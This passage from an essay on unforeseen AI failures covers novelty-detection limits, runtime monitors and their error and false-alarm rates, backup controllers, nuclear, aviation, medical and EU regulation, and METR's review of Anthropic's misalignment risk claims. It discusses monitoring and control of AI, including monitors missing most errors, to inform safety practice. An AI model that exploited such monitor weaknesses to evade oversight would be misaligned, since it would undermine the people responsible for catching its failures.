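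Another idea is to add an "anything else" class and train it on examples. Li and colleagues taught a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network flagged bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice. This class is another form of the catch-all hypothesis, and it contains only examples that somebody thought of.

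Li and colleagues also set confidence-based detectors to accept 95% of familiar images, and the detectors accepted an average of more than 60% of unfamiliar images as well. Some detectors do work, despite what the paper's title may suggest. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that several still score highly at separating a standard set of small photographs from other kinds of image, but that the scores are little help in identifying which kind of novelty caused an alarm.

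### When detection can be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked what any method for detecting unfamiliar inputs, existing or future, could achieve if trained only on familiar ones. They call detection learnable if the method's expected error approaches that of the best available detector as the training data grow, at a rate that holds for every combination of familiar and novel inputs under consideration.

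If every combination of familiar and novel inputs is allowed, detection isn't learnable by any non-trivial set of detectors, because the two kinds of input can overlap. For example, a grey, blurred picture might show a familiar street in fog or something new. The best policy is to accept such a picture if novel inputs are rare and flag it if they are common. The training data are the same in both cases, so no method can choose correctly in both.

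Even without overlap, detection isn't learnable if three conditions hold:

- For every possible input, at least one of the available detectors would flag it.
- There is no limit on how many different inputs a detector can accept.
- The detectors have a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many ways they can divide up a set of inputs.

A finite VC dimension makes ordinary classification learnable, but it isn't enough for learning to detect novel inputs. An input missing from the training data may be either a rare example of a familiar kind or an example of a new one.

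Fang and colleagues proved that standard fully connected networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite, and that a large enough network can then learn it. The proof assumes that familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, along with a mild condition on how mistakes are scored. Digital images meet the finiteness requirement, but a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. The theorem doesn't show that a practical amount of data would be enough.

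A system can learn to detect novel inputs under fairly mild conditions if every novel input is at least a fixed distance from every familiar one. When there are a finite number of familiar datasets, as developers have in practice, detection is also learnable if and only if one detector can be almost the best at both classifying the familiar inputs and flagging every kind of novelty under consideration. No one can check this second condition for kinds of novelty they have not imagined.

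In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang and colleagues extended the impossibility results to a measure that doesn't depend on the alarm threshold. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) uses a weaker definition of learning, under which some but not all of the negative results become positive. A developer who promises to detect anything unfamiliar is therefore relying on an assumption about how unfamiliar things differ from familiar ones, though these results don't show that a particular detector will fail on a particular road.

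### Novel inputs and hazardous ones

Even a perfect novelty detector would not be a perfect safety device. It would flag the odd-shaped trailer in area 4 of ISO 21448, which is new to the car but harmless, and it would not flag a familiar hazard like the person crossing mid-block in Tempe.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested how well detecting unfamiliar images catches a network's errors. They simulated a detector that always recognizes unfamiliar images, and paired two types of network with 27 sets of such images. Where the images showed new kinds of object, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors were on ordinary images. It also rejected correct answers. Doubling the brightness of the images reduced one network's accuracy from 94% to 80%, so a detector that rejected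 all the brightened images would reject four correct answers for every wrong one. Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a monitor by how many of the model's errors it catches.

By that standard, current monitors can do poorly. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested a small network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network made mistakes on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images. They then added three monitors. The first checks the aircraft's position and angles, the second checks four properties of the image, such as brightness, and the third compares the network's internal features with those that led to correct answers in training.

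| Monitors | Errors caught (% of all images) | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and angles | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Internal features | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together the monitors caught 48% of the errors but rejected 41% of the images. Rejecting 41% of the images at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate the categories and counted mistakes strictly, so better results are surely possible. They consider the current false alarm rate too high for safety-critical use.

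The image-properties monitor also did much better on some kinds of novelty than on others. When the researchers added heavy noise, it caught every error by rejecting every picture. When they added a moderate blur like frosted glass, it caught only 16% of the errors.

### What an operator would face

Even a much better detector can produce mostly false alarms if dangerous, unfamiliar scenes are rare. A fleet might meet a million scenes a day, 100 of them dangerous and unfamiliar. If its detector catches 90% of those and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest, it will produce 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones each day.

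| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous scenes (100) | 90 | 10 |
| Other scenes (999,900) | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only about one alarm in 112 is real. If each takes 30 seconds to check, an operator can handle 960 in an eight-hour shift, and eight or nine of them will be real. The fleet needs 10 or 11 operators a day just to check alarms, and they will probably get used to dismissing them. Ten dangerous scenes a day still raise no alarm.

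The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000 for half the alarms to be real. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the system would miss more dangerous scenes. The threshold usually used in laboratory tests, which accepts 95% of familiar inputs, would produce about 50,000 false alarms a day.

### Hazards left out of the answer

A model can also fail to warn about something it can describe. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested this in June 2026 with 64 written descriptions of chest scans. Each mentioned a lung nodule (a lump) and an unrelated emergency, such as trapped air pressing on the heart and lungs. Shin gave each description to four models under three instructions: work up the nodule in detail, report only the nodule, or report everything clinically significant. Two other language model runs judged whether each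 answer mentioned the emergency.

With the open instruction, the models reported the emergency almost every time. None ever did when told to "report only the nodule", which is unsurprising. The results from the request for a detailed work-up are more worrying, because under that request the models were free to report the emergency.

Shin also pasted a star or a faint disc onto chest images and had the models count pairs of ribs. The test imitated an experiment in which 83% of radiologists missed a gorilla on a scan.

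| Model | Emergency reported in nodule work-up | Star reported while counting ribs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 50% |

When asked to describe everything in the picture, the same models reported the star 79% to 96% of the time. The effect was weaker in 36 driving scenarios. In a smaller test of newer models, GPT-5 left out the emergency in every usable answer to the two narrow instructions. However, only nine comparisons were usable for the nodule work-up. Claude Opus 4.8 reported the emergency in 83% to 96% of cases, so the gap isn't inevitable.

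The figures are probably somewhat too low, because the judges read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer. When Shin repeated the nodule test with full answers, the two OpenAI models reported the emergency about 20% of the time, which still leaves a large gap. Some of the chest images were duplicates or not X-rays, but removing them didn't change the direction of the results.

Doctors know these emergencies well and the models can evidently recognize them, so they are closer to unknown knowns than to unknown unknowns. A novelty detector might not help, since the scan may look familiar. Adding a second model with a broader instruction did help. Shin gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the original description and GPT-4o mini's report, and asked it to flag any critical finding the report had left out. In 24 scenarios where GPT-4o mini alone had reported none of the emergencies, the two models together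 reported all of them.

The second model raised three false alerts on 24 scenarios without an emergency. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 32%. If it is one in eight, as in this test, and one scan in 1,000 hides an emergency, doctors would get about 125 false alerts for each real one. They might accept that for a life-threatening condition, but they would have the same problem as the fleet's operators.

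### A simple backup

An alarm is useful only if the system can then do something safe. One option is the Simplex architecture, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes as having three parts: a capable controller that engineers cannot guarantee, a simple backup controller that they can guarantee, and a monitor that switches between them. The backup can do much less than the main controller, an asymmetry that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats as fundamental to the design. A copy of the main controller would be a poor backup because, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains, copies can share the same design faults.

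Take a backup that simply brakes in a straight line. If v is the car's speed, t the delay before braking and a the deceleration, the car needs a distance of

vt + v² / 2a

to stop. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a half-second delay and a deceleration of 5 m/s², that is 10 + 40 = 50 metres. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup while a stationary obstacle is still at least 50 metres away.

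Engineers can certify a rule like this in the usual way, as they can the guards Bloomfield and Rushby propose. They don't have to explain how the network works, because the rule applies whatever command the network sends to the car. Dario and colleagues make a similar point about their monitor of position and angles, which checks measurements against fixed ranges. A monitor that learns its rule from data is harder to certify, for much the same reasons that the network is.

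But the certified rule may still rest on a wrong assumption. On ice, where the car might brake at only 1 m/s², it needs 210 metres to stop. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this problem by recalculating the region within which a robot's backup can guarantee recovery whenever conditions change. Someone still has to decide which conditions to measure. The monitor also needs a reliable distance to the obstacle, and the braking rule doesn't protect against a lorry approaching from the side.

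### Handing over and stopping

The system can instead hand control to a person, who can make sense of a scene that no backup program covers but needs time to do so. In Tempe, the operator had about 0.2 seconds' warning. If a person needs five seconds to take over, a car moving at 20 metres per second will travel 100 metres before they have control.

Remote staff may also have to help many cars at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo had designed its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation came in so quickly that a backlog built up and cars waited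 in the road.

The last resort is a minimal-risk stop, in which the car pulls over or halts where it is, an option that an aircraft in flight doesn't have. Stopping is often sensible, but its safety depends on where the car stops and what is around it. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged an injured pedestrian as it tried to pull over after a crash. Fortune (2025) reported that during the San Francisco power cut, some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of junctions and other drivers had to swerve around them. An analysis by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to move them in a particular order. A system that treats each car separately can't easily work out that order.

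Waymo had planned for a dark traffic light, but apparently not for so many at once. Smart Cities Dive reports that the company then updated its whole fleet to cross junctions with dark lights "more decisively". That should leave fewer cars waiting for guidance, but a car that has misread a junction may now be less likely to request it.

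## What do regulators ask for before approval when failures cannot all be listed?

If a regulator had asked Waymo before the San Francisco power cut what its cars would do at a dark traffic light, the company would have had a good answer. A more useful question would have been what happens when a great many cars need help at once for any reason, which a regulator could ask without having thought of a power cut.

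Regulators in different industries have settled on different questions, and each question can miss something.

| Field | Main question to the applicant | What the answer can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants (UK, US, Canada) | What happens to the plant if the AI fails? | A kind of harm nobody has considered |
| Aircraft (EU) | How did you train the system, and for which conditions? | A condition nobody has listed |
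| Medical devices (US) | What will you change after approval, and how will you test it? | A change in the hospital and not in the software |
| High-risk AI (EU) | Which risks are known or reasonably foreseeable? | A risk that no reasonable expert would foresee |

### Starting from the consequences

Nuclear regulators start from the damage an AI failure could do. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (Lee, White and colleagues, 2024), a joint paper by the British, American and Canadian regulators, describes this approach but isn't formal guidance. It sorts uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does without people. The grid might look like this, with some everyday examples in the bottom row.

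| | People decide, with the AI's help | The AI acts with little or no supervision |
|---|---|---|
| **A failure could seriously affect safety** | Helping engineers design a safety system | Controlling or protecting the reactor |
| **A failure would have little or no effect** | Searching old maintenance reports | Adjusting the heating in an office |

Engineers can check an AI-generated design before anyone builds it. If an AI controls a reactor, there may be no time to check what it does, so either the AI has to work or something more robust has to limit the damage. Lee and colleagues trust the second option more. They point out that no method exists for calculating how likely an AI component is to fail, and they don't think testing alone can provide much assurance. They often advise pairing the AI with the simplest technology that will do the job, so that unknown failures can't cause harm.

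Uses in the bottom row can turn out to belong in the top one. Lee and colleagues give the example of an AI that studies maintenance data from a plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. A badly maintained turbine may shut down unexpectedly more often, which can force the reactor to shut down too and put extra demand on the systems that protect it. Someone has to think of that chain of events to put the AI in the right row, even though a turbine failure may seem to have little to do with nuclear safety. Consequence-based review therefore still takes imagination, but mostly about the plant, which engineers understand much better than they understand a neural network.

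### Assuming that the AI will fail

The general method is to treat the AI as a component that may do anything, and then check that the rest of the plant stays safe:

1. Engineers list everything the AI can do to the rest of the plant, such as opening a valve or advising an operator. They don't need to list the reasons it might do so.
2. They assume that it does the worst of these things at the worst moment.
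3. They check whether the plant stays safe without the AI's help.
4. If it doesn't, they restrict the AI or strengthen the plant, and check again.

This deals well with unforeseen causes, for the same reason that Volvo's own brakes would have helped in Tempe.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Environment Agency examined two possible uses of AI in a 2023 trial. According to their report, *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*, users should assume that the AI's probability of failure is 1 where the consequences of failure are significant. Suppose the AI has to deal with a disturbance that happens once a year, and a release of radioactivity must happen less often than once in 10,000 years. The table shows how reliable the backup has to be.

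| Assumption about the AI | Times a year the plant needs the backup | How often the backup may fail |
|---|---|---|
| It fails in one disturbance out of 100 | 0.01 | 1 time in 100 |
| It fails in every disturbance | 1 | 1 time in 10,000 |
| It also causes a new disturbance every day | 366 | 1 time in 3.7 million |

The last row shows that a worst case must specify how the AI fails, as well as set its failure probability to 1. An AI that keeps creating emergencies is much worse than one that does nothing when the plant needs it, because even a good backup will eventually fail if the plant relies on it often enough.

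Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for ONR, describes a stricter version, in which engineers show that the system is safe for every possible output of the AI. Nobody then has to decide whether any particular output is correct, but the engineers must first know the full range of outputs. The output format may limit that range, ordinary software may cap it, or a physical stop may prevent a valve from opening too far.

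Adelard considers this feasible only if the outputs are simple or physically constrained. One difficulty is the number of combinations. If the AI sets two controls with 100 positions each, engineers have 10,000 combinations to consider, and with ten such controls they have 10²⁰. The order of the outputs can also matter. Adelard warns that an AI's output may swing back and forth while its input stays almost constant, so a valve that is safe in every position might still wear out from moving between them.

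A useless system can also pass this test. Adelard points out that a random number generator with the same output limits would be no more dangerous. British operators have to reduce risks to as low as is reasonably practicable, so they must also show that the AI is preferable to conventional equipment.

If some outputs are dangerous, an operator can make two other arguments. The first is that other equipment or a person will prevent the harm. This depends on noticing the problem in time, and Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs. The second is that the AI removes more risk than it adds, for example by keeping workers away from radiation. This may well be true, but showing it requires an estimate of how often the AI will fail, which nobody knows how to calculate.

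The method works best where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. An AI might propose 100 designs for a component, of which 99 are bad. That does no harm if engineers can reliably test each design with conventional software and keep the good one. But they can reject a design only for faults their tests cover.

### What the British sandboxes found

A regulatory sandbox is an exercise in which companies and regulators work through a proposed use of a new technology before anyone applies to use it. One case in the 2023 pilot was a glovebox, a sealed container in which robot arms would process highly radioactive material. Participants didn't think anyone could quantify the AI's reliability, and they feared that trying to would encourage the wrong behaviour.

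Their main solution was to replace the glovebox with a container strong enough to withstand any force they could imagine a faulty arm exerting. It then doesn't matter much whether the arm swings at the wall because of poor training data, an ageing motor or something nobody thought of. They also discussed using weaker arms.

But the wall protects only against force. In a note from an early workshop, a participant asked whether the robot could change the form of the material or introduce a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons. Either might help to start a nuclear chain reaction, which could happen inside an undamaged container. The question was one of several dozen notes on a shared board, and a review of the container's strength wouldn't have turned it up.

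Some of the pilot's other recommendations are useful precautions against surprises. Operators should freeze the AI's algorithm, start by using it as an adviser, and assume that its training data are inadequate whenever they move it to a new task. They could also watch for side effects, such as more radioactive waste than expected. An increase could reveal a problem before anyone knows the cause, but only if someone has decided to measure the waste.

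ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a follow-up with more detailed cases, including one in which an AI would examine X-ray images of welds. A human radiographer would review every image in which the AI found a serious defect, but only a sample of those it cleared. The target is to detect 90% of serious defects, with 95% confidence. By the same reasoning as the zero-failure rule, the AI could meet this target by finding 29 serious defects in a row, because a system that detects exactly 90% would have a 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%, chance of doing so.

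That test is practical, unlike the billions of hours needed for an airliner, but a system that only just meets the target still misses one serious defect in ten, and a test on 29 ordinary defects gives little evidence about whether the system would find an unusual one. Every defect the AI misses ends up among the cleared images, where the human check is weakest. If the radiographer looks again at 5% of those images, 19 out of 20 missed defects will get through to the next safeguard.

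One of the waste-sorting proposals has a better arrangement, in which an AI would pick out particular items by sight and a gamma detector that doesn't use AI would then check how radioactive they are. The AI finds about 80% of the items, while the existing manual process has no known sorting errors. The detector can catch many of the AI's mistakes because it measures radiation directly, so an odd shape or bad lighting won't affect it in the same way.

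ONR found no fundamental reason such uses would be incompatible with British nuclear rules. This conclusion is cautious and isn't a formal regulatory position. It is based on limited information about systems that each do one task and don't learn in use. ONR also suggests starting with strict controls, some of which operators could relax as they learn how the AI behaves.

### RegLab

The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, has made the idea international with its *International RegLab Project*. The project consists of four sandbox exercises between March 2025 and August 2027, with regulators or technical bodies from seven countries. The cases are hypothetical, so RegLab tests the regulators' procedures more than any AI. Companies don't gain approval or an endorsement by taking part.

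The first exercise was about an AI that looks for anomalies in a plant's incoming data. About 30 regulators, operators and suppliers met in Toronto in October 2025, according to NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*. One question was whether an AI that can explain its answers needs less protection around it. Participants decided that explanations are essential but not enough if safety depends heavily on the AI, and that independent layers of defence are still the foundation (NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*). They also wanted better evidence of data quality.

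Topics for the later exercises include cyber security and the use of AI to develop safety cases (Sefta and Smeatham, 2025, *International Regulatory Sandbox*). Safety cases need particular care because, if similar models help to design a plant's systems and to write the argument that those systems are safe, the argument may leave out the same hazards as the design.

An obvious weakness of sandboxes is that regulators and companies work together to get a technology into use. The British follow-up had "accelerate" in its title. ONR says a separate, independent team will judge any real application, which should help. The exercises still help find unknown knowns because they bring together plant operators, AI specialists and several regulators. They are less likely to reveal a failure that appears only when the system runs.

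### Learning assurance for aircraft

An aircraft can't carry walls thick enough to contain every possible failure, and it can't stop mid-flight when something goes wrong. Aviation regulators therefore look closely at how engineers make each component. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has adapted this approach to machine learning and calls it learning assurance. Its second concept paper on machine learning, from 2024, sets out the process for systems that assist people or work with them.

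The applicant first defines the operational design domain of the learned component. For a camera system that looks for runways, this might include the aircraft's height, the weather and the time of day, with a range for each. The applicant then shows that its data are complete and representative for those ranges, and has someone independent verify the data and the training. The applicant also tests whether the model still works on unseen data and on slightly disturbed inputs. Engineers repeat some of the checks after converting the model into the software that will run on the aircraft, because the conversion can change the model's behaviour.

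This would probably have caught the problem with the runway classifier trained on morning pictures. Its operational design domain would have included the middle of the day, and anyone comparing the domain with the data would have noticed the lack of pictures from noon, even without knowing that the network relied on shadows.

The comparison works only for conditions on the list. If nobody thinks of a new reflective paint, the data can cover every listed range without including any runway painted with it. Adding conditions helps, but each condition split into five ranges multiplies the number of combinations by five, so applicants have a good reason to keep the list short.

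It can also be hard to tell whether a system is still within its domain. Adelard describes an object detector approved only for certain lighting. Checking whether an image meets that condition is much harder than checking whether a number is within limits. Adelard suggests using a narrower domain that a monitor can check, or changing the surroundings, such as by installing lights. Changing the surroundings is easier for a nuclear site than for an airline.

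It is also unclear how much a good process proves. Rushby and colleagues suggested that good practice in conventional software may give engineers confidence that no serious faults remain, but Adelard argues that the benefit is smaller for machine learning, where engineers can't remove the faults one by one. The practices for machine learning are also new and may soon be out of date. Learning assurance is a sensible way to prevent known mistakes with data, but it doesn't give a regulator a failure rate.

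EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, from November 2025, would turn this work into detailed specifications. The public could comment until February 2026. The proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and EASA intends it to support AI in other parts of aviation later. It isn't binding until EASA adopts a final text, so for now applicants still have to agree much of the detail with the agency case by case.

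### Approving changes in advance

Makers of medical devices often want to retrain a model after approval, but American law can require a new application for a change that might significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In 2022, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power to approve some changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. In its final guidance on these plans for AI, issued in December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for making them and an assessment of their effects.

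Suppose a company sells software that reads heart scans and wants to make it work with a new ultrasound probe. The steps would be roughly as follows:

1. The company describes the change precisely. "Improve the software" would be too vague, but "retrain the model to accept images from this type of probe" might be acceptable.
2. It explains how it will collect new data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update. It sets the passing score before it sees any results.
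3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, and the effect of making all of them together.
4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device.
5. If the retrained model passes, the company can release it without another application. If it fails, the company can't release it under the plan.

Caption Guidance, software that coaches people as they take ultrasound images of the heart, is an early example of a product with a predetermined change control plan for future modifications. The FDA authorised the software in February 2020, after a study in which eight nurses without specialist training used it to take scans. The FDA highlighted the maker's use of the plan in its 2021 action plan for AI in medical software, before Congress had written such change control plans into law.

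Crabtree and colleagues worried that many small permitted changes could add up to a large one. The FDA's requirement to assess all the changes together partly addresses this concern. If a new version can pass while being one percentage point less accurate than the version before, ten updates could lower accuracy by ten points. Comparing every version with the original prevents this.

The plan does much less about changes nobody planned. One kind is a change that the company discovers it needs but that the plan doesn't cover. The company then has to follow the ordinary rules and may need a new application. This is slower, but someone outside the company may look at the change.

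A hospital may also buy different scanners or start treating much older patients. These changes don't modify the device, so they don't automatically trigger the plan's tests. A company that monitors performance may notice any resulting decline, but only after approval.

The hardest case is a planned change with an unplanned effect. Suppose the company tests its retrained model on 1,000 scans, including 20 from patients with an unusual heart shape. The model used to read 18 of those 20 correctly and now reads 10. Its overall accuracy has fallen by 0.8 percentage points, so it would pass a test that allows a fall of one point. The company could set a separate passing score for these patients, but only if someone knew beforehand that they might be affected. Retraining the runway classifier caused the same kind of problem.

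### What counts as reasonably foreseeable?

The EU AI Act covers uses from exam marking to medical devices, so it can't specify tests for each. For high-risk systems, Article 9 requires providers to identify and analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights. They must also consider foreseeable misuse.

This duty covers more than the provider's own list. The word "reasonably" suggests an outside standard, so a company can't escape the duty by failing to look. If crash reports from a rival's cars show that a common sensor misreads a new sign, the problem is probably foreseeable even to a company that hasn't read them. The duty therefore extends into the blind pane of the Johari window, which contains hazards that others know about and the developer doesn't.

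Article 9 leaves out hazards that no reasonable expert would have thought of. It also covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users adequate information. It may therefore exclude a foreseeable social effect of many companies using similar systems, if no single provider can do much about it.

Lawmakers have a fair reason for requiring companies to analyse only foreseeable risks. A duty to find every risk would be impossible to meet, and it would be odd to punish a company for failing to analyse something nobody could have imagined. But courts and regulators will usually decide what was foreseeable after something has gone wrong, when they are open to hindsight bias.

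Other parts of the Act depend less on foresight. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. A provider that follows it well would be using something similar to the nuclear method. But the wording is general, and a chatbot that helps screen job applicants has no obvious safe state equivalent to shutting down a reactor. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by more than a year.

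General-purpose models, which people can use for almost anything, have separate rules. Providers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. The Act defines these risks partly by their actual or reasonably foreseeable effects on society, so foreseeability matters here too.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also follow a structured process to identify other risks. They agree to run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour and, usually, to have independent outsiders evaluate their models.

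This is the closest any of these regulators comes to requiring a search for unknown unknowns. But it only requires companies to search, and nobody knows what share of natural flaws open-ended audits find, so a company could test conscientiously, find nothing and still have a dangerous model. A company could also decline to sign, as Meta did, and try to show another way that it complies with the law.

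### METR's review of Anthropic

An outside reviewer can at least judge how well a company has searched for failures. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, did this in its October 2026 "Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report". Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers don't want.

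METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because of the limits of what the models could do and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. However, METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

The argument from limited ability resembles the argument about the glovebox. If a robot arm is too weak to break the wall, engineers don't need to predict how it will move. Similarly, a model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is safe in that respect, whatever its aims. But each new model tends to be more capable than the last, whereas an arm's strength is fixed by its motors. Someone therefore has to repeat the examination for each model, and the argument will eventually stop working.

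The review also shows the value of access. METR saw examples, left out of the public version, that led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. These facts were in the hidden pane of the Johari window, and outside testing might not have revealed them. But METR could not learn from Anthropic's files about a danger that Anthropic had never noticed.

### Preparing for rare disasters

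Several people have proposed stronger rules. In "Algorithmic Black Swans" (2024), the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that regulators concentrate on immediate problems, such as biased lending decisions, and neglect rare disasters that could affect a whole society. Companies have little reason to prevent such disasters because most of the harm would fall on others. Kolt proposes "algorithmic preparedness", five principles for writing rules that cover longer-term risks, and compares the task to preparing for pandemics and financial crises.

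The point about incentives is convincing, especially for unforeseen harms, which a company can't easily insure against or price. Kolt's criticism of the EU AI Act is now partly out of date, since the final law covers general-purpose models much more fully than an early draft did. The examples are also mostly known unknowns. Someone who worries that AI will distort public debate has already named the harm, even if nobody can say how likely it is. Preparing for named disasters may help with unnamed ones, as a hospital with spare beds can treat victims of any disaster, but the benefit depends on how general the preparations are.

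Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made more specific proposals in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026). Companies developing the most advanced models would face compulsory risk assessments and outside testing, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could block dangerous training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he would require a company to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

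The zero-failure rule gives a rough idea of what such a wait could achieve. Suppose testers run 10,000 copies of a model for 90 days, in independent and realistic situations, without a serious failure. That is 900,000 days of use, enough to show with 95% confidence that serious failures happen less than once in 300,000 days. If the company then runs a million copies, a model at that limit would fail more than three times a day. The wait would expose many common problems, but it couldn't rule out rare ones or those that take more than 90 days to develop. It would also ensure that if testers find something alarming, the model won't yet have helped to build its successor.

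Axios reported in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage. The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic can afford evaluators and delays that might put a smaller rival out of business, and a company that helps write a test will probably know how to pass it. The leaders of several competing companies had supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, perhaps because they share his worry or because they would all welcome protection from newcomers.

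Whether the rules would work depends less on Anthropic's motives than on who chooses the evaluators, who pays them and whether they may publish what they find. Rules that apply only above a high capability threshold would also do less harm to small companies. METR's review suggests that outsiders with good access can reach conclusions uncomfortable for the company, but without such rules, a company can decide how much to show them.

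In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call for reform of institutions and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to be transformative, but think the speed of its effects will depend more on people and organisations than on the technology's abilities.

Resilience, like the nuclear engineers' method, does not depend on predicting the cause of a failure. A hospital that can work for a week without its computers is safer whether they fail because of a cyberattack, a faulty update or something no evaluator has imagined. Resilience therefore protects against unforeseen causes better than any test of a model. It also protects against models whose developers ignore the rules.

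But resilience works only if society survives the first failure and has time to respond. Paper records wouldn't help against an engineered pandemic, so it would be risky to rely on resilience without also examining the most capable models. Resilience is also expensive, and the hospital, not the AI company, pays for the backup. The incentive problem Kolt describes therefore remains unless governments make developers contribute.

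## How do regulators learn from failures that appear after release?

A society that survives a failure can use it to prevent others. In 1937, more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that nobody had tested for safety. The following year, Congress required drug companies to show that a product was safe before selling it. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) trace modern adverse event reporting, the collection of reports of harm and near misses from products in use, back to that law.

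Before an unexpected failure can help protect anyone else, somebody has to notice it, report it, find the cause and correct it. A regulator or an industry body then has to turn the correction into a test or rule for everyone. A company that quietly fixes its own product without sharing the correction leaves its competitors exposed to the same fault.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but it had no established way to warn other airlines. The danger was an "unknown known", because United's pilots knew about it but the TWA crew did not.

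In 1976, NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report anything that worried them to NASA, including their own errors. NASA's analysts can call the reporter for details, and they remove the reporter's name before sharing the report.

The system works largely because pilots benefit from using it. NASA can't punish anyone, and the FAA waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. A pilot who has strayed off course and suspects that a controller noticed therefore has a good reason to file a report. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

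Pilots have a personal reason to report near misses, because they risk dying in the crashes that better reporting would prevent. At an AI company, engineers may know about a near miss, but the company decides whether to disclose it and may lose customers or face a lawsuit if it does. The closest equivalent to pilot reporting would probably be a confidential channel for individual employees, in addition to the reports that companies file.

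### A reporting system for AI

Gailmard and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of American reporting systems and compared the design of 11 systems, covering medicines, transport and digital security. They recommend two levels of reporting for AI.

| Question | Their answer |
|---|---|
| What must companies report? | At first, only narrowly defined severe events, such as safety-critical failures, security breaches and unexpected malicious behaviour |
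| What may people report voluntarily? | Less severe harms |
| Who reports? | The main developers must; businesses and individuals who use the systems may |
| When? | No single deadline, but their examples range from one day for crashes of automated vehicles to 72 hours for data breaches |
| What protection do they get? | No punishment for a prompt and honest report, unless there was wilful negligence or misconduct |
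| Who sees the reports? | The agencies with the right expertise, and the public in anonymised form |

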